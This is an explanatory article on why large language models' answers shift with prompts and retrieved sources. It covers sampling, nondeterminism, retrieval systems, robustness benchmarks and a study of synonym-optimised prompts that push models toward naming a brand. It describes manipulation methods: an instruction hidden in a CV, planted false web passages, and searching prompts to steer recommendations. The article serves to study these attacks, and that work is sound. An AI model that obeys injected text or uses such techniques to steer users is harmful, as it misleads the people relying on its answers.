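# How prompts and retrieved sources change the answers of large language models, and how this can be exploited

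## How a model's answer depends on the text it is given

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. A chat assistant's software gives the model a text that contains the user's question, and the model's continuation is the answer. The weights stay the same from one user to the next, but this text, called the prompt, differs every time. The company that runs the assistant adds instructions to the prompt, and many assistants also add passages from a database or the web, whose writers may be unknown to both the company and the user. Each of these parts can change the answer, and some people now write web pages to change it.

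The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from the system built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. This distinction matters here because the system, rather than the model, often selects the text that goes into the prompt.

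### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Most leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network whose "attention" mechanism weighs how much each part of the input matters for the piece that comes next. At every step the network computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

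p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, appends the chosen token to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favors tokens with higher scores. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 100%. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before choosing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes two common ways to do this: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

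The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

So each answer is one draw from a distribution over possible answers, and changing the prompt changes that distribution. The size of the change depends a good deal on the model's original probabilities. If there are again two competing tokens at T = 1, and a change in the prompt raises the first one's score by 1, its probability rises to 73% if it was 50%, but only to 99.6% if it was 99%, which hardly anyone would notice.

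Even temperature zero does not make answers repeatable in practice. In a September 2025 study, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of Thinking Machines ran the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model from the Qwen family and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different token can lead to further differences.

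The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, so the number of other users affects the batch size, which affects the order of the additions. When He replaced the relevant routines with ones that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though generation slowed down. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this noise in individual tokens' probabilities and found that it matters for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but is negligible near 0 or 1.

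### One stream of text

For an assistant that uses documents, the prompt has three main parts, and the answer is a draw from

p(answer | developer instructions, question, documents)

The model receives one sequence of tokens, although the notation suggests three separate inputs. Labels inside the sequence mark the source of each part. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists a system role for instructions and constraints, a user role for outside input, an assistant role for the model's earlier output, and a tool role for tool results. Reserved tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls structural delimiters, mark where a message begins, and the model learns to parse them during training.

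The role labels are also coarse. In its first public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) used the user role both for what end users type and as "a catch-all" for any other data the model should see. Under that scheme, a passage from a stranger's website can have the same label as the user's question.

Developers try to teach models to rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the model should favour the higher one when two conflict. Text in attached files and tool outputs ranks lowest, and the rule thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* is to treat any instructions found there as information. Models tend to follow this ranking because of their training, but the software does not enforce it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's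 National Cyber Security Centre contrasted this with databases, where a programmer can separate commands from data so strictly that the database engine never executes the data. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a format whose delimiters are reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so an outsider could no longer fake the labels. Everything in a document counts as material to read, however it is phrased. The model still has to be trained to act on the labels, and even then it may not always do so.

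### One question in a retrieval system

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model facts that were not in its training data. Suppose a city library runs an assistant, and a visitor asks, "Is the main branch open on Easter Monday?"

Some work happens before the visitor arrives. Software cuts the library's web pages into passages and sends each one through an embedding model, a network that turns text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors go into a database. When the question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the retriever, the component that picks the passages, compares it with the vector d of every passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

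similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The retriever ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top k, say five. The software pastes them into the prompt with the library's instructions and the visitor's question, and the model writes an answer based on the full prompt.

The score measures how similar a passage is to the question, not whether the passage is accurate. A notice from 2019 that the branch closes on Easter Monday and a notice from this year that it opens may score almost the same, since both concern the same branch on the same holiday. Only the top k passages reach the model, so when k is five, the sixth has no influence on the answer, however accurate it is. A visitor who instead types "Are you open over Easter?" produces a different vector, which may retrieve a different set of five. New wording can therefore change the answer both through the question that the model reads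 and through the documents that the retriever puts beside it.

### How a search agent differs

The retriever in the library's system runs once, over pages the library chose. A search agent is a model that runs its own searches, usually over the open web. Given the same question, it might write two queries, one for the library's opening hours and one for public holidays in the city. The search engine returns titles and snippets. The model opens two pages, finds that they conflict, searches again with the current year in the query, and writes its answer.

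An agent runs the sampling loop described earlier, with interruptions for tool calls. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host its open models, describes how a model can call a tool in the middle of its reasoning. The surrounding software must then pass the reasoning, the call and the tool's output back to the model, and sample again until the model reaches a final response. Every page the agent opens therefore becomes part of the prompt for its next decision.

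Documents have more influence on an agent that searches repeatedly than on a one-pass system. A page can supply a claim for the answer and also a name or phrase that the agent uses in its next query, which determines what else it finds. Randomness also enters at more steps, because the model samples the queries as well as the answer. The pages are not curated, so anyone who can publish one that ranks well for a likely query can put text before the model.

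### Perturbation, manipulation and chance

A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer, such as a misspelling ("Easter Munday"), a polite paraphrase or a different layout. Manipulation is a deliberate change to the prompt or the sources, meant to move the answer toward something the person making it wants. For example, a rival bookshop might edit a public wiki page to say that the library closes at Easter. If the library changes its hours and updates its page, the correct answer has changed, and this is neither perturbation nor manipulation. Perturbability is how far a model's answers move when its prompt or its sources change, whatever the reason.

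The usual measure of manipulation is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the output does what the attacker wanted. If a planted passage yields the attacker's answer to 37 of 100 questions, the rate is 37%. If the model also gave the attacker's answer to 10 of those questions without the passage, the passage accounts for less than the full 37%. The rate also depends on whether the test counts cases in which the retriever never picked the passage, since leaving them out raises it.

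A model's answer can also vary by chance, so one run per prompt is not enough to tell whether a difference came from the wording or from random sampling. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each combination. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt version explained 36% of the variance, the choice of model 41%, and repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt 11%; the rest came from prompts affecting some models differently from others. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and repeated sampling 34%. These shares do not apply to factual questions, which have far fewer good answers. Some of the prompt versions added a creative persona or a worked example, which are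 meant to change the output, so the 36% does not measure sensitivity to small changes in wording.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares repetition with small changes of input more directly, on two small, older models. With identical prompts at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Slightly altered inputs raised these shares to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. But the measure counts any difference in wording, and most such differences don't change the substance. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), for example, ran GPT-5 three times on the same task because users can't set its temperature. The individual test cases could differ between runs, but the success rate stayed close to 96%.

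A careful experiment on manipulation therefore needs repeated runs of the original prompt, the prompt with harmless changes, and the prompt with the planted text, all scored on what the answer claims. Chance and typos mostly scatter the answers, whereas a successful manipulation shifts them toward one particular claim. The statistics can reveal this shift, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Which changes should move the answer

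To be useful to a library, a model's answers have to change with the text it is given, because this year's opening hours are in the library's documents and not in the model's weights. Researchers call the answer a model gives to a question without any accompanying text its parametric knowledge. In the notation of *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a prompt consists of a context c and a query q, and a knowledge conflict arises when c contradicts the model's answer to q alone. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two further kinds of conflict. Documents can contradict one another, and a model's memory can be inconsistent, so that it gives different answers to different phrasings of the same question.

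In some cases, the kind of fact determines whether a document should change a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) introduces a set of questions that separates static facts from facts that change over time and facts that depend on the viewpoint. A document that reads "The capital of France is London", the example in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), should not change the answer, but a newer document on who holds an office should. On a disputed matter, one document should perhaps add a view to the answer without replacing the others.

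Most real cases are less tidy, and it is tempting to settle them with a rule, either "follow the documents" or "trust the memory". In May 2024 a search engine that followed its documents advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, on the strength of a joke in a forum thread. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use this case to open an argument that no fixed rule can be right everywhere. They score a system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of contexts that are right. The expected score of a fixed rule is then

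S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

This is a straight line between the rule's score when every context is right and its score when every context is wrong. A decision maker who knows π can switch rules as π changes, and so does at least as well as any single rule at every value of π.

The GRACE benchmark keeps a question fixed and changes only the context. With a Qwen model, methods that follow the context scored between 64 and 72 (on a scale where 100 means all correct) when the context was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. If we take 68 and −65 as typical scores for the first group, following the context gives a better average score than Astute RAG only when more than about two thirds of the contexts are right. The model's memory is also unreliable, since without any context it answered 43% of the questions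 correctly and 45% incorrectly.

A more refined idea is to let the size of the disagreement decide. AdaCAD, an existing method, measures how far the context shifts the model's next-token probabilities and leans harder on the context when the shift is large. Pham Van and Tran found that this size was the same whether or not the model's own answer was right, so it reveals a conflict without revealing who is wrong. On questions that a Llama model answered correctly by itself, AdaCAD turned 70% of the wrong contexts into wrong answers, against 20% for the same model reading the context normally. In their analysis a sound decision needs two terms:

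log odds that the context is right and the memory wrong = log prior odds + log weight of the evidence

The prior is how often the supplied context is correct in the particular deployment. The evidence must concern one source on its own, such as how consistently the model states a fact when asked several times without the document. The researchers' own system supplies both and scored 45 overall on GRACE with the Qwen model, against 29 for the best alternative. The gains disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

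The theory assumes that deployments differ only in how many contexts are wrong, and that the wrong ones are similar in every deployment. This is reasonable for outdated notices and gaps in a database, but much less so when someone writes the wrong passage on purpose. That person can make it resemble the right ones and choose a question on which the model has little stored knowledge to weigh against it. Knowing that 95% of its passages are accurate therefore does little to help a library judge the one that the bookshop planted.

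## One question asked in many wordings and formats

Answers also move when nobody plants anything. To measure how far perturbations move them, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. They put the same questions to a model in several equivalent forms and compare its accuracy. The simplest measure is the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst:

spread = max_j A_j − min_j A_j

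Here A_j is the accuracy under prompt version j. If five versions of a test give 81, 80, 79, 78 and 62%, the spread is 19 points, nearly all of it due to the version that scored 62%. Adding versions can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread from 30 versions is hard to compare with one from five.

### Example order, layout and separators

Much of the early work concerned few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the real question. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that small changes to such a prompt, for instance in its phrasing or answer labels, could shift performance by up to 30%. Correcting for the model's bias toward certain answers removed part of the effect. A year later, Lu and colleagues reported in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that accuracy varied widely when only the order of the examples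 changed, and that the best order for one model was often not the best for another. Sclar and colleagues then built FormatSpread, which estimates how much performance varies across many equivalent layouts that differ in details such as capitalization, spacing and punctuation. On some tasks they found differences of up to 76 points.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the solved examples in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge. They tried 30 symbols, including the comma, the hash and the line break. Depending on the symbol, accuracy ranged from 34 to 52% for Llama 3.1 8B (8B means 8 billion weights), from 42 to 65% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 31 to 60% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could rank any of these models first by choosing the symbol. Accuracy still varied by 16 percentage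 points for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

GPT-4o had the widest spread, 46 points, from 33% with the question mark to 79% with the "@" sign. Its mean over all the symbols was 69%, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance, so a typical separator lowered the score far less than the spread suggests. The effect also depended on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had spreads of only 2 to 10 points.

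When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Llama 3.1 70B's average score on a test of common sense rose from 52% to 78%. This suggests that the errors often came from the prompt's layout rather than a lack of knowledge. In a separate task, Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a key in a list of examples, and its attention to the right key rose by 25% when a line break replaced a space.

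The order of examples in a prompt matters less than it used to. Bertsch and colleagues found in 2024 that models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order, and people who use chat assistants mostly ask questions without giving examples. More recent studies therefore focus on how the question itself is worded, including the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users, and they test some of the large commercial models.

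### Two models with the same average

Suppose the library tests two assistants, A and B, on ten questions, each in five wordings. All the numbers here are invented.

| Wording | Accuracy of both | Questions A gets wrong | Questions B gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 80% | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Polite request | 80% | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Keywords only | 80% | 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| With a typo | 80% | 7, 8 | 1, 2 |
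| All lower case | 80% | 9, 10 | 1, 2 |

Both assistants average 80% with a spread of zero, but A answers no question correctly in every wording, while B answers eight. A visitor who gets a wrong answer from A can get the right one by rephrasing the question, and a majority vote over the five wordings would make A correct on all ten questions. Rephrasing does not help with the other two questions for B, which gets them wrong in every wording, apparently because it lacks the information.

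Real tests show a milder version of the same pattern. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool for altering prompts. One alteration replaces a word with another that people easily confuse with it. On ARC-Challenge, this changed around fifty of each model's answers but left the accuracy of every model tested almost unchanged, because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

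### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, run on eight models. It uses six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA), logic (LogiQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). It alters the prompts in four ways. Word-level changes introduce typos, delete small words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Added framing gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the questions' vocabulary, sentence structure or both.

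The alterations rarely changed a question's meaning. For the kinds of alteration most likely to distort a question, another model compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found five that had lost something essential. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, can break a comparison. Three human experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with the model in 94% of cases.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt, and how many percentage points it lost. For padding, framing and paraphrases, the loss shown is for the variant that lowered accuracy the most.

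| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Typos | Padding | Added framing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
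| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Typos lowered every model's accuracy more than paraphrases did, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on GPT-4o's paraphrases than on the original questions. The difference is partly due to the number of typos. By default, the software gave each word a 50% chance of receiving typos, and few people make that many. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos increased, so a single typo should lower accuracy much less than the table suggests. The paraphrases were cleanly written, and the researchers note that a language model's rewrite may standardize a question and so make it easier for another language model.

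The two commercial models also lost points. Claude Opus 4.5 handled padding and paraphrases well but lost 6.5 points when the software inserted runs of extra spaces, more than it lost to typos. GPT-5 lost more to paraphrases than any open model, and more to typos than all but one. It ran with minimal reasoning, though, so these figures probably understate what it can do. Its paraphrase loss is also very uncertain, since resampling the benchmarks gives a range from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

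Quotation marks caused the largest loss in the table, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, half of its original value. Tran, citing an earlier version of the paper, gives the maximum loss as 12% and says that two models changed places in 63% of cases. In the current version, the 63% refers to any change in the ranking of the six open models, including a single swap between neighbors.

Spearman's rank correlation gives a better idea of the size of these changes. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, and with six models, swapping two neighbors lowers it to 0.94. Without solved examples, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which is between one and two such swaps, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Padding therefore reordered the models substantially, while most other changes mainly reordered models with similar scores.

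### What "half of the variance" means

Romanou and colleagues also measured the kind of instability that separates assistants A and B. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these scores in two:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The variance within questions is large when the model's answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the question's form changes. The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. In the invented example, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both assistants. All of A's variance is within questions, so its brittleness score is 100%. All of B's is between questions, so its score is 0%.

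In *Brittlebench* the score was about half for most of the open models and at least a quarter for the commercial ones. For a model with 80% accuracy and a score of one half, the variance within questions is 0.08. The chance that it answers one of two randomly chosen forms of a question correctly and the other incorrectly is twice that, or 16%. A score of one half therefore does not mean that half of the answers changed, but one question in six would still be a lot for a library.

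There are reasons to treat the half as a maximum. Each prompt was run only once, so random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. The score also depends on which alterations are chosen, since harsher ones automatically raise it. But it may be too low in one respect, because Y stays at 0 when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, so the score misses that change.

Multiple-choice tests also miss failures that appear when a model has to write more than a letter. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model had copied broken words from the prompt into its code, which put a space in the middle of a variable name and stopped the program from running, even where its logic was right. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, padding reduced the same model's score from 65% to 20%, while added framing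 raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54% to 66%.

### How much of it is rigid scoring

Simple scoring software may reject a correct reply, such as "the second option" when the expected answer is "B". Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording and format comes from scoring errors like this. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which differed in how they worded the instructions, labeled the options and asked for the answer. They scored the multiple-choice tests in two ways. Log-likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using its written reply, which can mislead when the model would have begun that reply differently. The other method used a second language model as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether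 the reply matched the correct answer.

Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, and the average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge is not always necessary, because the models were about equally stable under both methods on a mathematics benchmark where the conventional software already recognized equivalent expressions.

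But Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which they take as support for their view. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. That share was 14% on ARC-Challenge, for the same Gemma 2 whose average had barely moved, and 48% on the much harder GPQA. Better scoring removed most of the variation in the averages, but the instability of assistant A remained.

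*Brittlebench* is open to the same objection because its software accepted only answers inside a fixed tag. When the prompt contained solved examples, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 11%. Random guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25%, so many of the model's replies were probably missing or unreadable rather than wrong. The headline loss of 21.6 points comes from the same model and the same alteration.

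In the main results, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.1 points on average. A separate analysis of the same three changes excluded questions where the software could not find an answer. There the loss was 2.8 points, or 2.4 when the model reasoned step by step. The comparison is rough, and part of the gap may arise because the second analysis pools all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. Still, a loss of two or three points seems more believable for a leading model than five or six, and step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce the loss.

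The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or damaged questions, and where the studies overlap, on clean rewording, *Brittlebench* also found small effects for seven of its eight models. The very large spreads reported in older studies are the most doubtful, especially those based on log-likelihood scoring. However, some real uses resemble a rigid scorer. If a library's software reads the model's reply to update a calendar, a correct answer in an unexpected format also fails.

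### Synonyms, and a clinical test

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of vocabulary and sentence structure separately. One version of each test replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentences, for instance from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points, and rearranged sentences lowered them by an average of 1.6.

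The first figure is surprising next to *Brittlebench*, where new vocabulary lowered no open model's score by more than a point. An example from the paper with the larger drop suggests a reason. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although the researchers had told it to preserve technical terms. A psychology student might also stumble over this option, since the original names a theory and the replacement does not. Some of the 7.7 points therefore probably reflect lost information, even though nobody picked the synonyms to mislead.

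This would also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU (the correlation was 0.84). The smallest models scored little better than chance to begin with, or worse, so their scores could hardly fall, while a large model that knows the theory by its name can lose much more. Kostić and colleagues present the correlation as evidence that scale does not bring robustness, but on the other two benchmarks the larger models lost less.

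SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, also tests the scoring argument. Synonyms lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.4 when it could match in part, and 1.8 when answers were scored by similarity in meaning. These scales are not equivalent, because a similarity score gives partial credit to wrong answers too. Even so, more lenient scoring reduced the loss without eliminating it. Model rankings were also steadier than in *Brittlebench*. They hardly changed on MMLU, because nearly all the models' scores fell together and the original scores ranged widely, from 13 to 86%.

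The third benchmark, AMEGA, has the highest stakes. Physicians wrote 20 diagnostic cases from 13 specialties, with 135 open questions. A language model checks the replies against 1,337 criteria drawn from clinical guidelines and gives up to 50 points per case. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score by 1.25 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.1 points to synonyms, GPT-5 mini 2.1 and Mistral Large 2.4.

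These losses are modest, and for many models they were not statistically significant. But an average over cases can hide a lot, as it did for the library's assistants. Failing to recommend a follow-up appointment may lower a model's score about as much as missing a dangerous drug interaction, and gains on one case can cancel losses on another. A hospital testing such a system before using it would need to know which recommendations changed when a doctor described the same patient in other words.

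### Telling a shift from chance

Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer to count, and the wording of the answers varies from run to run even when the prompt stays the same. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis for such cases. The method tests whether answers to the altered prompt differ from answers to the original by more than the original answers differ among themselves.

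Suppose the library collects 20 answers to the original question and 20 to an altered one. As in retrieval, the similarity of two answers is the cosine between their embeddings. The 20 original answers form 190 pairs, whose similarities make up a distribution P₀, the ordinary variation among answers to the same question. Pairing each original answer with each answer to the altered question gives 400 more similarities, the distribution P₁. If the alteration has no effect, P₀ and P₁ should look alike.

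The method then calculates how far apart they are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P₀ + P₁):

JSD = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M)

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. JSD, which is zero when P₀ and P₁ are identical, is the effect size. To test whether chance could have produced it, the software repeatedly pools the similarities from both groups, splits them again at random and recalculates the divergence. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a divergence at least as large as the real one. If only 1% do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

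Researchers put various instructions to "act as" someone before a question. Medical roles changed the answers little, while unrelated roles changed them significantly.

The p-value deserves some caution. Forty answers yield 590 similarities, but these are not independent, because every answer takes part in many pairs. Shuffling the similarities as if they were independent can make a result look more certain than it is, and shuffling the answers themselves would be safer. The effect size also matters, because a large enough sample will make even a trivial shift statistically significant.

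The choice of embedding is another weakness. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, assumes that distances between embeddings follow human judgments of similarity. An embedding model may well place "The branch is open on Easter Monday" very close to "The branch is closed on Easter Monday", and the test would miss the one change that matters to the visitor. The test can detect that answers have changed, but someone still has to read them to see whether they became wrong.

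### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

To a reader, a typo leaves a question as it was. The model, however, receives different tokens, because a misspelled word usually breaks into several unusual pieces, and every later calculation starts from these. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of what follows. At each layer of the network, a list of numbers called the hidden state represents the text so far. Let h₀ be the hidden state for one prompt and h₁ the one for an equivalent prompt, with Δh = h₁ − h₀. For a small difference, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives the change in the log probability of the next token y:

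log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

The gradient g describes how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the product cannot exceed the two lengths multiplied together:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖

If this upper bound were close to zero, equivalent prompts would have to produce almost the same probabilities. Liu and Chu measured the length of the gradient and the distance between equivalent prompts at each layer, using 12 templates and models of up to 4 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank toward the later layers, but the distance grew from nearly 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it. In an image classifier, by contrast, the layers mostly move pictures of the same kind closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move equivalent prompts further apart, and that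 nothing then forces the outputs to agree.

As an explanation this is incomplete. A high ceiling permits a large change but does not produce one. The actual change also depends on the angle θ between the gradient and the difference:

g · Δh = ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ

Suppose the bound is 1. At an angle of 90 degrees the probability does not change, and at 60 degrees the log probability rises by 0.5, which takes a token from 40% to about 66%. A distance of 70 is also rather far for an approximation that holds over short distances. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too. The researchers scaled all of the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distances in the language model evidently had no such limit and may have grown partly because the vectors became longer.

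Two further results give the account some support. The bound correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and the outputs became more alike when the researchers forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer. The second result is not very surprising, since making two internal states equal removes much of what could make the outputs differ.

The account also leaves open which answers will change. Answers are easiest to reverse when two tokens are nearly tied, as in the earlier example. This fits the human check by Hua and colleagues, in which the hardest benchmark had the most unstable answers. How much an edit disrupts the tokens is a poorer guide. Some of the changed answers that Tran lists followed a doubled space, which lengthened the token sequence, and others followed the swap of one word for a similar one, which left its length the same.

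## Prompts written or altered by someone else

Accidental rewording shifts answers in no particular direction, but someone who tries many wordings in advance can choose one that shifts the answer the way they want. People often use prompts that others wrote. Chatbots suggest questions, websites publish collections of prompts, and some services rewrite a user's question to get a better answer. The model then receives those words as the user's own message, and developers train models to give user messages priority over text in a document.

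### Synonyms chosen to favor a brand

*LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) studies a prompt provider that wants a model to name a certain brand more often. The provider cannot change the model's weights or the developer's instructions, but it can test prompts before offering them. Both the prompt and the answer have to look normal, or the user may stop using the service. The model itself may have no commercial bias. By contrast, the "brand favoritism" that *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists among manipulative patterns in chatbots may come from the training data or the developer's commercial interests.

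The researchers first tested ordinary paraphrases. They wrote 524 questions about 77 kinds of product and 11 social or historical topics, and put each one 1,000 times to six small open models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 0.5B and two versions of Llama 3 8B). They counted how many replies named a given brand in the first 64 tokens. Gemma never named Instant Pot in reply to one question about pressure cookers, but always did in reply to another. The first question asked about durability and the second about presets and a digital display, so a shop assistant might also have recommended different cookers.

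Synonyms keep the request much closer to the original. The researchers compiled their own dictionary of 94 words for shopping questions, because existing ones suggested odd replacements, such as "raw" for "newest". Software combined the synonyms into many versions of each question, estimated how likely the model was to begin its reply with the brand, and kept the most promising version. It differed from the original by at most seven words. The researchers collected 1,000 replies to each version and calculated the gain:

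gain = share of replies naming the brand after the change − share before

The largest gain was 78.3 percentage points. With 1,000 replies in each group, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 2.2 points, so chance cannot explain it. But this was the best result among 2,207 altered prompts on each of six models, and most synonym swaps did very little. The average gain for brands was 0.43 to 2.05 points, depending on the model, even after excluding brands that the original question never produced or produced in more than half of the replies.

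A provider can still profit from a rare success by testing its prompts and offering only the best. Lin and colleagues compare the cost with social media advertising, at $0.004 to $0.01 per view, and conclude that a few extra mentions would pay for an altered prompt. This looks too optimistic, because they count the cost of a single model run, while the search has to score every candidate prompt, of which one question had 6,144. At their prices for Mistral, that search would cost about 37 cents, as much as some 90 ad views at the lowest price. A prompt with a gain of 0.43 points would need more than 20,000 uses to recover that cost, while one with a gain of 50 points would need fewer than 200.

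Part of the effect may come from words that often appear near a brand in the training data. Models asked for a "reliable" streaming service almost always named Netflix, which online articles often describe with that word. However, the researchers could not find such a word for every successful prompt. Gemma's gains were larger at lower temperatures, as expected from the softmax formula.

The search needs token probabilities that the commercial models did not provide, so a provider would have to search on an open model without knowing whether the result would carry over. Results sometimes did carry over to the commercial models. A one-adjective change to a question about gas stations, selected using Gemma, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that named Shell from 42% to 90%. Across the most successful prompts, the relative gains of one Llama 3 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation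 of 0.86, but the correlation was weak or absent for most other pairs of models.

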